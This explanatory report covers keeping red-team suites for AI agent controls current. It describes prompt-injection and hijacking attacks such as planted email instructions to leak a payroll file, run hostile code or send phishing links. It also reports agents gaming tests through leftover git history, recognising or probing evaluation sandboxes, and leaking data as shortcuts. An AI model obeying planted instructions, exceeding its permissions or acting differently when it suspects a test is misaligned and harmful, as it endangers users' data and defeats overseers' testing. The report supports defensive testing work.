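# Keeping red-team test suites for AI agent safety controls current: refresh practices and ownership

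## What a red-team test suite for agent controls contains

A red-team test suite is a maintained collection of staged attacks that developers run against an AI agent to test its safety controls. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, such as by sending email, running code or browsing the web. A control is anything that limits or checks what the agent does. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games, which pitted "blue teams" against enemy "red teams", and then to cybersecurity, where specialists imitate an attacker's methods against a computer network. The term has a looser meaning in AI. People at a CSET workshop in December 2024 generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods and that the field had no best practices for it.

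*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance on highly capable AI from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. The same model with different tools and permissions is therefore a different system to test.

### An office assistant and its controls

An AI office assistant might read an employee's email, send messages on her behalf and run short programs, for instance to add up a spreadsheet. It might have four controls. A permission list names the mailboxes, folders and tools it may use. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, isolates its programs from the rest of the company's network. An action monitor (a set of rules or a second AI model) checks each action before it takes effect and blocks suspicious ones. Human approval holds back some actions,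 such as sending a file outside the company, until the employee confirms them.

Email is the obvious way in, since anyone can write to the employee and the assistant reads whatever arrives. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, when someone plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may read, such as emails, websites or code repositories. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI red team, describes a nearly identical hypothetical case in which a scammer hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant that summarises the mailbox passes a malicious link on to its user. The attack works because language models often struggle to separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process.

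A suite needs cases in which an attacker hijacks the agent and cases in which the agent breaches its limits without an attacker. In the second kind, an assistant might send a whole client list to an outside service because that was the quickest way to finish a job. NIST, NSA and CISA use "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, excluding those caused primarily by hijacking. The permission list should block a forbidden action whether a stranger's email or the agent's own shortcut prompted it.

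### One test case, field by field

A test case is one scenario with a task, an attack, an environment and a rule for deciding whether the control failed. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses three parts: a goal, which is the specific violation the test looks for; the starting state of the environment; and a verifier, a program that inspects the finished run and returns 1 if the violation happened and 0 if it did not. A case for the office assistant needs a few more fields because it tests one particular control.

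| Field | Content for this case |
|---|---|
| User task | Summarise the unread email and draft, without sending, replies to any requests for a meeting |
| Starting state | A test mailbox with a dozen invented messages, and an invented payroll file in a folder the assistant may read |
| Where hostile text enters | The body of one message from an outside supplier |
| Attack | An instruction in that message to send the payroll file to the supplier, stored word for word |
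| Forbidden action | Sending anything outside the company |
| Control under test | The action monitor. Permission list and sandbox keep their normal settings; a script stands in for the employee and approves every request |
| Pass rule | After the run, the test mail server holds no message to an outside address, and the sandbox's network log shows no outside connection |
| Harmless twin | The same mailbox with an ordinary supplier message; the assistant must finish the summary and the drafts |

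The approval script is deliberately careless because if a cautious person refused the request, the payroll file would not be sent and the monitor's failure would go unnoticed. The pass rule covers two ways the file could leave because the assistant could also try to send it by running a program.

The harness is the software and simulated environment in which the case runs. It sets up the mailbox, starts the assistant, records every step and clears everything away afterwards so that one run doesn't affect the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, reports that the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the git history (a record of changes to code) left over from earlier runs.

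Next, a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the case passed. Anthropic recommends programs where possible because they are quick, cheap and reproducible, with models for open-ended judgements and people to check the model graders. The grader should look at what happened in the environment before it considers the agent's own account, because an agent can claim to have refused after carrying out the harmful step. Similarly, if a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Feng and colleagues rank the evidence. They use the final state of the environment wherever it can settle the question, then the record of tool calls, and the agent's words only when the words are themselves the harm, as when the agent discloses a password.

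The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the control failed. Suppose the team runs the supplier case 20 times and the file leaves the company in three of them, a rate of 15%. If the transcripts show that the assistant ignored the hostile text in eight runs, the monitor had only 12 forbidden actions to catch and missed three, or 25%. The 15% rate measures the assistant and monitor together, while the 25% rate measures the monitor alone. A team that records only the combined rate could switch to a model that follows hostile text more often, see the rate rise, and wrongly conclude that the monitor had got worse.

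Two companion runs help prevent misleading test results. The first uses a harmless version of the scenario to check that the agent can complete the task, because an assistant that crashes on opening the mailbox leaks nothing and would otherwise pass. Feng and colleagues build such a baseline for every scenario. Across four agent products, these harmless runs succeeded only 70.5% of the time on average, so incomplete work is common enough to be mistaken for safety. The second companion run repeats the original scenario with the monitor off. CSET similarly suggests that tests of a model's defences always include an unguarded version for comparison. If the payroll file isn't leaked even without the monitor, the case doesn't test the monitor and needs rewriting.

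### Red-teaming, regression testing and benchmarking

People use the same cases, and often the same harness, for three activities with different purposes, and results from one cannot replace results from another.

Open-ended red-teaming looks for failures that nobody has yet described. A tester given a week with the office assistant might report a finding that calendar invitations also carry outside text into it, a route that the permission list wasn't designed to cover and the suite doesn't test. If she finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the result depends on who she is and what she thought to try. Testers need not always act as attackers; Bullwinkel and colleagues also play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

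A regression test is one that the team reruns after every change to see whether a fixed fault has come back. Anthropic expects regression tests to pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop points to something broken, and expects tests of new agent capabilities to start with a low pass rate. A red-team suite can divide attacks the same way. Last year's supplier email should fail every time, while a new attack may succeed often until somebody repairs the control. Averaging the two kinds into one score hides whether an old attack works again and how often new ones succeed.

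With agents, "every change" includes changes made by other people. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a system's behaviour can shift without any edit to the host application's code, for example when the model provider releases a new version or the documents the system draws on change. The company running the office assistant may therefore need to rerun its suite even if it has changed nothing itself.

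Benchmarking compares systems by giving them all the same cases. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public benchmark, gives agents realistic tasks and plants instructions in the data their tools return. The score can help a buyer choose between two models, but the buyer learns much less from it about the office assistant's permission list, which was not part of the benchmark. Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that benchmarks measure notions of harm that predate them. Red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find new categories of harm, which can then go into new benchmarks.

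Official guidance also separates benchmarking from red-team testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, describes benchmarks as useful when time, expertise or money is short, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated evaluation, excludes both red-team testing of safeguards and evaluations of agents, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. A red-team suite for agent controls falls under both exclusions, so its maintainers can borrow from benchmarking practice, but that guidance doesn't cover all of their work.

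### The maintenance cycle

A suite stays useful only if teams keep adding new findings to it and making repairs based on its results. This work is a loop of seven steps.

1. Design. The team begins with a description of the agent, its tools and its controls, and a list of the harms that would matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take, which for the office assistant means starting from "payroll data leaves the company" and asking how. The product is a set of scenarios.

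2. Attack. Testers take the scenarios and a working copy of the system, try to make the controls fail, and come away with transcripts, the full records of each attempt. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems do this before a control goes into use, with AI attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

3. Review. Reviewers read the transcripts and sort real failures from faults in the test. A grader may have counted a harmless message to a colleague as a leak. What remains is a list of confirmed findings, each with its severity and the control that let it through, and a second list of tests to mend.

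4. Repair. A confirmed finding goes to whoever runs the control, and a changed control comes back. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them. The handover deserves attention because, in CSET's account, red-teaming measures security without improving it. A finding that nobody picks up leaves the office assistant exactly as exposed as before.

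5. Keep the case. The team turns the finding into a permanent test case with the fields shown above. Feng and colleagues keep four files for each retained run: the attack plan, the log of tool calls, the transcript and the verifier program. Somebody who never met the original tester can then reconstruct what happened.

6. Rerun. The repaired control now faces the whole suite, old cases included, and the team gets a record it can set beside the previous one. Running the new case alone would be cheaper, but repairs can introduce new risks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues warn. They can also do too much: a monitor tightened after the payroll leak might start blocking ordinary invoices, which the harmless twins of other cases would reveal.

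7. Revise. Results, planned changes to the agent and news of attacks elsewhere all feed a decision about the suite itself: which cases to add, correct or drop. The revised suite, with any gaps it has exposed, is the starting point for the next round of design. Anthropic calls a suite "a living artifact", one that needs continuing attention and a clear owner, meaning a named person or team answerable for it.

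One round of red-teaming and repair is rarely enough. Microsoft ran repeated rounds on its Phi-3 language models, a method Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. The aim was to make attacks more expensive, since Bullwinkel and colleagues regard a guarantee of safety as unrealistic.

### What a pass means

When every case passes, the team has learned only that these attacks, as worded, failed against this version of the agent and its controls, in this simulated office, on these runs. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show that none does. One leaked payroll file proves a weakness, but no number of runs without a leak can rule one out, because other attacks remain untried. CSET adds that readers often take a statement that a company has red-teamed its model as an assurance that the model is safe.

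Any of these conditions can fail on its own. The supplier could put the same request in a calendar invitation, or watch the first attempt fail and write a better one. The company could give the assistant a new tool. A failure that occurs once in several hundred runs will probably not show up in 20. A team that tested the model without the mail server, the permission list and the monitor has not tested the system the employee uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several components.

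How much a passed test shows also depends on the kind of control. An action monitor that judges the content of messages has to handle endless rewordings, and a stored attack tests only one of them. A permission list that allows no outside recipients should block the payroll email however the supplier phrases the request, so a few well-chosen cases cover many more of the possible attacks. The remaining risk is a misconfiguration, such as an old mailing list that forwards to a private address. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit such misconfigurations.

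## How a test suite goes stale

A test suite can lose its value even if nobody changes it. Attackers invent methods it doesn't cover. The company swaps the model, rewrites the prompt, or adds tools and permissions. Developers fix or train the system against the stored cases until nearly every system passes them, and newer models get better at recognising when they are being tested. Most of these causes produce a low or falling attack success rate, as do real improvements to the controls.

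### Attackers invent new methods

A static test reuses an attack unchanged, so it reflects what its author knew when writing it. A real attacker can develop an attack against the specific system they face, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The suite's results don't change while the attacker does this, so the team learns about the new attack from an incident or from fresh red-teaming.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's AI testing centre, gives the clearest measurement of how large this gap can be. The centre was then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name now on the published experiment, and has since taken the name on its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

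CAISI used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of hijacking tests built by researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo has four simulated environments, each with its own tools: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud files), Travel (flights, hotels and restaurants), Slack (workplace messages and web pages) and Banking (payments and account records). Each scenario pairs a user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. For Workspace, Inspect Evals lists 40 user tasks, such as finding out who else is invited to a networking event, and 14 injection tasks, such as deleting a particular file from the user's cloud drive. The attack is the wording around the injection task that tries to make the agent obey. AgentDojo's standard attack is worded as an instruction that overrides earlier ones. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

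The benchmark needed work first. CAISI's staff spent several days improving it, which included fixing bugs in the default scenarios. They also removed some tasks of low quality, according to U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the catalogue entry for the resulting code. Then they added injection tasks for three risks that AgentDojo had not covered:

- Running hostile code. The agent had a command line on a Linux system that stood in for the user's computer, and the injection task was to download and run a program from an untrusted address.
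- Mass theft of data, for example by sending all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.
- Automated phishing. The agent was to email everyone the user had a meeting with, adding a link to supposed meeting notes that an attacker could control.

CAISI frequently got the agent to comply in all three areas. AgentDojo had serious gaps even though it was well regarded and had come out only the year before.

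In the main experiment, the agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's hijacking attempts. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on held-out user tasks, because an attack tuned to one task might not work on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked when CAISI tried them in the Travel, Slack and Banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target environment.

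The model stayed the same between the two measurements, so the 11% depended at least as much on the old attacks as on the model. Anyone who had read it as a determined attacker's chance of success would have been wrong by a factor of about seven, even before allowing for repeated attempts. But the experiment covers only one model, which is now two years old. CAISI also mentions no action monitor or human approval step around the agent, so its figures measure the model's own resistance to hijacking, not how often a payroll file would get past all four of the office assistant's controls.

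Later tests suggest that the problem persisted after that model, but they don't show how large it is now. Inspect Evals lists a success rate of 7.31% for AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. That rate may be falsely reassuring, as the 11% was. The stronger attacks from the joint exercise are not public, so outsiders cannot try them on newer models. CAISI may not publish such tests soon either, since the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

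Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help run computer networks, cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks bypassed several existing defences. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that static tests create a false sense of security and describes a public hijacking competition in which entrants broke every agent. He also says some recent models have made "incredible progress", so a 2026 model may not do as badly as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

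### The system changes

The same text can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) contrasts a sandboxed chatbot with an agent that can write to a database. The office assistant could become more dangerous in an afternoon if the company let it read the whole shared drive instead of one folder. A successful hijacking could then expose far more, but the supplier case would still check for one payroll file and still pass.

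New tools create attack routes that no existing case covers. For example, no AgentDojo scenario could test whether planted text would make the agent download and run a hostile program until CAISI gave the agent a command line. The planted text then often made the agent do so.

A change can also break a test case but make it look like a pass. Suppose the stored attack names an email tool that the company has since replaced. A capable agent may work out which tool to use instead, but a weaker one gets an error and sends nothing. The grader finds no message to an outside address and records a pass. The harmless twin doesn't reveal the problem, because it only asks for drafts and never uses the sending tool. The run with the monitor off does reveal it, because the agent fails to send the file even when there is no monitor to stop it.

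Changing the harness, the software that runs the agent and its tool calls, can shift results too. Inspect Evals has its own version of AgentDojo, which uses a different harness, and compared its results with those on the original leaderboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate was similar, at 7.31% on the leaderboard and 8.5% in the new version. For a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the rate was 47.69% on the leaderboard and 31.4% in the new version. Inspect Evals doesn't explain the 16-point difference. A team that upgraded its harness and installed a new monitor in the same week could see a drop of that size and attribute it to the monitor.

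Timing is often the best clue to this kind of staleness. If many unrelated cases change results on the same day, the team should look for a change in the model, prompt, tools or harness before drawing conclusions about the controls.

### Developers repair or train against the known cases

After the payroll leak, the quickest repair is a rule that blocks emails resembling the supplier's. A better repair stops payroll files from leaving the company by any route. The stored test case passes with either one, so the team can't tell from the result which repair it has. Training can also make the stored case pass without fixing the wider weakness, and this is harder to notice. If transcripts from the suite end up in the next model's training data, the model may learn to refuse those particular emails without getting better at refusing others.

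Software testers call the general problem the pesticide paradox. Boris Beizer named it in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), where he argued that any method for preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler ones that the method can't deal with, just as spraying the same pesticide every year leaves the insects that survive it. As programmers fix the bugs their tests reveal, the remaining bugs are increasingly the ones those tests miss, so the tests keep passing but find less and less. Agent security has the added difficulty that attackers deliberately look for gaps in the tests.

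When a test suite goes stale, the system handles the stored cases better than new versions of the same attacks. If a monitor blocks a malicious supplier email from the suite every time but misses a third of new rewordings, somebody has probably fixed that case without fixing the underlying weakness. To measure this gap, a team needs a held-back set, which is a set of cases that the people who build and train the system haven't seen. Without one, the team sees its results improve but can't tell whether the weakness remains.

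There is less direct evidence for this cause than for new attacks. Natanzi and Tang list contaminated benchmarks among the risks from people who can influence a model's data, and private held-out evaluations among the defences, but they don't measure how often contamination happens. CAISI found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks far better than its predecessor but was vulnerable to new ones. Training on the known attacks could produce that result, but so could a general improvement that the red team found a way around, and CAISI's account doesn't show which happened.

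Tests of hacking ability are a looser parallel. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, says that additional training and human expertise enabled his company's agents to surpass every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells continuous red-teaming, so it gains when customers distrust fixed tests, and Slater doesn't say that it trained the agents on the test cases. Still, his account suggests that agents can quickly surpass public tests once a developer targets them.

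### The suite saturates

A test suite is saturated when nearly every system passes it. In a hacking benchmark, this means that nearly every model succeeds at the tasks, while in a suite for agent controls it means that nearly every attack fails. The scores then bunch together at one end, and the suite no longer shows which of two systems is better.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, showed that a simple defense can be enough to make a test suite stale. They put a language model between an agent and its tools as a filter. It receives the user's task and each tool result, removes anything that looks like a planted instruction, and passes the rest to the agent, which needs no retraining. On AgentDojo, the standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent in 57.69% of cases, and in none with the filter.

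Bhagwatkar and colleagues list three other defences that had already cut attack success rates on AgentDojo to 0.95%, 0.47% and 0%. Those differences are too small to help a buyer choose between these three and the new filter, so AgentDojo was no longer useful for comparing their security. It could still separate some of them by how much ordinary work they allowed. With no attack present, the agent completed 83% of user tasks with no defence, 74% with the new filter and about 54% with CaMeL, the earlier defence that had also reached 0%.

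Bhagwatkar and colleagues built the filter, but they don't think it solved the problem. They attribute its results to the benchmarks' software bugs, flawed measures of success and, above all, weak attacks. In InjecAgent, another public benchmark, the "enhanced" attacks worked less often than the basic ones, probably because they looked so obviously malicious. A filter that spots crude attacks can get a perfect score on such a test and still miss a careful one. Faulty grading can also hide saturation. On Agent Security Bench, the measured attack success rate with the filter was still 16.33%, partly because the benchmark counted some harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

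Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore propose attacking in three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one fails. The first stage uses the existing stored attacks. The second uses templates that disguise the malicious request more carefully. In the third, a language model given information about the defence repeatedly rewrites the attack based on the results of earlier attempts. They report that this exposes failures that static attacks miss, which suggests that a zero on AgentDojo does not mean an agent is secure.

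Test suites can saturate quickly. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Axios was writing about tests of what models can do. Tests of controls may saturate at a different pace, because a better attack can suddenly make an easy suite hard again.

### Models recognise that they are being tested

If an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, its test results may not show how it behaves in real use. This matters little for a permission list, which blocks the payroll email whether or not the agent suspects a test. But if the agent ignores the supplier's instruction because the mailbox looks fake, the action monitor has no harmful action to detect and goes untested.

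Test environments often contain clues that they are fake. Several AgentDojo tasks refer to events in May 2024, and some involve websites with made-up names that end in a number. The test mailbox has a dozen invented messages, while an employee's real mailbox would contain years of correspondence.

One of the two main ways to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each had come from. It measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's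 older ones. If that trend continues, an unchanged test suite will become easier to recognise with each new model.

Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which nine models scored up to 0.83 at recognizing tests overall and up to 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their figures don't show whether recognition of agent tests has risen or fallen. Both probably overstate how often models recognize tests in ordinary runs, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted.

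The other method counts how often a model raises the possibility unprompted, and here the rates vary widely:

| Year | Model and setting | How often the model mentioned being tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, over the course of its training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, in one alignment evaluation | Roughly 9% of transcripts |
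| 2026 | Several models controlling a simulated robot, where they showed their reasoning | 19% of single-turn episodes; 6% when the model acted step by step |

Li and colleagues give the 2025 figures. The Opus 4.7 figure is Anthropic's, as cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), and the last row comes from *SayDo* (2026), a robot-control safety benchmark. The settings differ too much for the table to show a trend. The rates are also probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models which don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of runs, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of being tested.

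The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. These correlations don't establish that suspicion changed the models' behaviour, because the episodes that looked most like tests may also have been the ones with the plainest danger. In one episode, one model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a simulated test, but decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid anyway, and did so. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

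AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from April 2026, shows how difficult it is to remove the clues. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only network access was internal connections to language models, and told it to learn what it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username. With a single request, it obtained the names of more than a thousand customised models, which it used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

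From these details and what it already knew about AISI's work, the agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. It had orders to investigate, but an office assistant summarising email would have less reason to inspect security certificates. AISI warns that removing every detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

### What old tests still catch

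Last year's cases are still worth keeping as regression tests, even when a team can no longer learn anything about new attacks from them.

The filter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to zero, so the suite no longer distinguishes that filter from another good one. But if a configuration mistake disabled the filter, the next run of the old cases would easily reveal it, because the same agent fell for the attack in more than half of cases without the filter.

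Changing the model can also make test results out of date. Going by the AgentDojo leaderboard, if a company switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to save money, an attack it had stopped worrying about would work nearly half the time. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards too, and Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests among the defences.

Attackers have reason to retry old methods because sending an existing attack takes almost no effort. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks in the competition also worked on other models, depending on the model. So an attack that no longer works on one company's assistant may still work on the model that replaces it.

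These comparisons show that old tests would catch a fault if it returned, but not how often faults return in practice. Measuring that would require records from teams that rerun their suites over several years. The argument also applies only to tests that can still fail. A test whose attack depends on a tool the company has removed will always pass, whether the monitor is on or off.

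## What software security does to keep its tests current

Software security teams had to maintain collections of old attacks long before AI agents existed. When someone reports a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), an engineer finds an input that triggers it, patches the code to remove the flaw, and confirms that the input no longer does any harm. The input then stays in the project's test collection, and a program reruns it whenever the code changes.

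*Fuzz Testing & Crash Regression*, from the handbook of the software consultancy VirtusLab, adds the condition that the test must pass with the harmful input still in the collection. Otherwise, somebody could clear a failing test by deleting the input. The handbook also separates replaying stored inputs from searching for new ones. A replay is short enough to run before developers accept a change, while a search can take hours and should run on its own schedule.

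### Incomplete fixes and returning flaws

The best evidence on how well this routine works comes from zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Project Zero, a Google security research team, began tracking them systematically in 2019 and checked how many were variants, close relatives of flaws already reported. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) gives the count for 2020. Stone (2022) covers the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) covers all of 2022.

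| Period | Zero-days detected in use | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Google suggests three possible reasons for the rise from 25% to 41%: attackers may be using more variants, vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly, or defenders may have become better at spotting variants. It thinks the answer is probably a mixture, so the rise doesn't prove that patches got worse. More recent figures don't settle the matter, because *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days for 2025 but doesn't give the number of variants.

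Stone calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants. She often saw vendors block only the route used in the sample exploit they had received, which left other routes to the same flaw open.

Some patches didn't even block the known exploit. Between late 2018 and early 2020, attackers exploited four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer's old script engine, and Google attributed all four exploits to the same group. After Microsoft patched the second flaw, the demonstration exploit for it still worked. Rerunning that exploit on the patched browser would have revealed the problem.

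In other cases, rerunning the old exploit would probably have given false reassurance. One iPhone fix checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum, and attackers later exploited a variant. On Windows, attackers reused a flaw in the printing system by changing little more than the message type.

A stored exploit is most useful when a later change undoes a patch. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, in 2013. A change in 2016 brought it back, and Google counts it among the zero-days that attackers exploited in 2022. Google labels only two of the 17 variants from 2022 as cases where a patch was later undone. Stone argues that more thorough patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first part of that year. But Google's list suggests that replaying old exploits unchanged would have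 caught only a few of them, because finding most of them required someone to look for new variants.

Incomplete patches still leave software open to attack. In July 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that, according to Rapid7, appeared to bypass the patch for a weakness shown at a hacking competition that May. In an announcement carried by Zawya, Kaspersky, which sells security software, traced the problem to an incomplete fix from 2020.

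A test can pass because it checks for only one kind of harm, as a Windows case from 2026 shows. The hacking group APT28 had used a malicious shortcut file to run its own code on victims' computers, and Microsoft's February patch stopped the code from running. *A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) reports that when researchers at the internet company Akamai tested the patch, the victim's computer still contacted the attacker's server and sent it login data that could help the attacker impersonate the user or crack the password. Microsoft had put its new check at the end of a chain of steps, and this contact happened near the beginning. Microsoft later acknowledged that attackers were exploiting the remaining flaw (iTnews, *Incomplete fix for Fancy Bear exploit opens zero-click hole in Windows*).

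A test that only checked whether the attacker's program ran would have passed. The office assistant's supplier case avoids this mistake by checking both the mail server and the network log.

Stone recommends four steps after each discovery: find the underlying cause, search for similar flaws elsewhere, compare the patch with the cause, and study the attacker's technique so that defenders can block it too. The search for similar flaws includes asking why existing automated tests missed this one. A team maintaining an agent test suite could ask the same question about every incident, since the answer may reveal a group of missing cases.

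### OSS-Fuzz and ClusterFuzz

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, continuously fuzzes open-source projects using a system called ClusterFuzz. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers identify and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026).

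Each project has a corpus, a set of inputs that the fuzzer alters to make new ones. According to Google's glossary, the fuzzer automatically adds inputs that reach code that earlier inputs didn't reach. In *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz*, Google also asks developers to add inputs that once triggered bugs. It recommends keeping the corpus as small as possible while still reaching as much of the code as possible.

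Google runs the service, but it wants the code's owners to maintain the fuzz targets, the small programs that feed inputs into the code. It also recommends building those targets along with the project's other tests. A change that breaks a target then causes a visible error, which the developer who made the change can fix right away.

ClusterFuzz also checks repairs. According to Google's *Fixing a bug*, it reruns each stored test case daily on the latest version of the software until the failure disappears, then marks the bug as fixed and links to the range of code changes that contains the fix. An agent team could likewise close a finding only when the stored attack stops working, even if the person responsible for the repair already believes it is fixed.

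*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) examined about a million OSS-Fuzz sessions and found that the share of code reached kept rising as fuzzing continued, and that changes in this coverage helped to find bugs. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz and colleagues report that the test programs used for fuzzing kept finding bugs for a surprisingly long time without updates, provided they still built. Some lost coverage as the software around them changed, and Görz and colleagues added measurements to OSS-Fuzz to help developers notice this.

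A project can spend years in OSS-Fuzz and still contain serious flaws. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three such projects, including GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux desktops. The security researcher who audited them concluded that fuzzing needs active human oversight and that raising code coverage is often not enough. A line of code counts as covered once any input reaches it, but a flaw on that line may appear only with a particular value.

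In a 2023 GitHub discussion, open-source developers were pleasantly surprised that their new fuzzers hadn't found any bugs. OSS-Fuzz had never run them because a maintainer had forgotten a setup step. Another participant warned that changing the input format might cause the automatic clean-up to discard most or all of the saved corpus. A red-team suite can also fail unnoticed. If a new group of attacks never runs, the dashboard shows no successful attacks from that group, so the team should check the number of completed runs along with the results.

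### Project Wycheproof

Project Wycheproof is a set of tests for cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data and check digital signatures. Each test, called a test vector, pairs an input with the correct result. According to an early description of the project copied by Darknet, Google engineers started it because the company relied on many libraries written by others, which repeated known mistakes too often and for too long. Avoiding those mistakes required knowing decades of academic papers, and the tests let developers use some of that knowledge without having read the papers.

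The Wycheproof collection covers known attacks, inconsistencies in technical standards and other implementation errors, according to Packagist's *c2sp / wycheproof*. Contributors propose additions publicly. The maintainers store the test vectors as structured data, separate from any library's code. Trail of Bits, a security company, explains that a developer uses them by writing a small harness that reads the file, passes each input to the library and compares the result with the expected one. The same file can therefore test many libraries in different programming languages.

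Each test vector is labeled "valid", "invalid" or "acceptable", as skills.sh's *Wycheproof* describes. The library should accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, but either response may be reasonable for "acceptable" ones. Agent suites could use a label like "acceptable" too. If the office assistant reads a suspicious email and asks the employee what to do, a strict grader might count that as a failure to finish the task, even though many companies would welcome the question.

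Wycheproof's data was evidently easier to hand over than everything needed to maintain it. Google's security team used to maintain the project, but by 2024 the community had taken over under an arrangement between Google and C2SP, a volunteer project for cryptographic specifications, according to a notice preserved by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The maintainers were still updating the documentation, according to the notice. Trail of Bits' file list also includes scripts for Google's internal build system, which would be of little use to outside volunteers.

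The project survived the change. openports.pl's *The security/wycheproof port* lists a copy dated May 2026 for the OpenBSD operating system. A developer who installs a packaged copy won't receive newer vectors until somebody updates the package. Similarly, a company that copies a public set of agent attacks into its own suite has to update that copy to get newer attacks.

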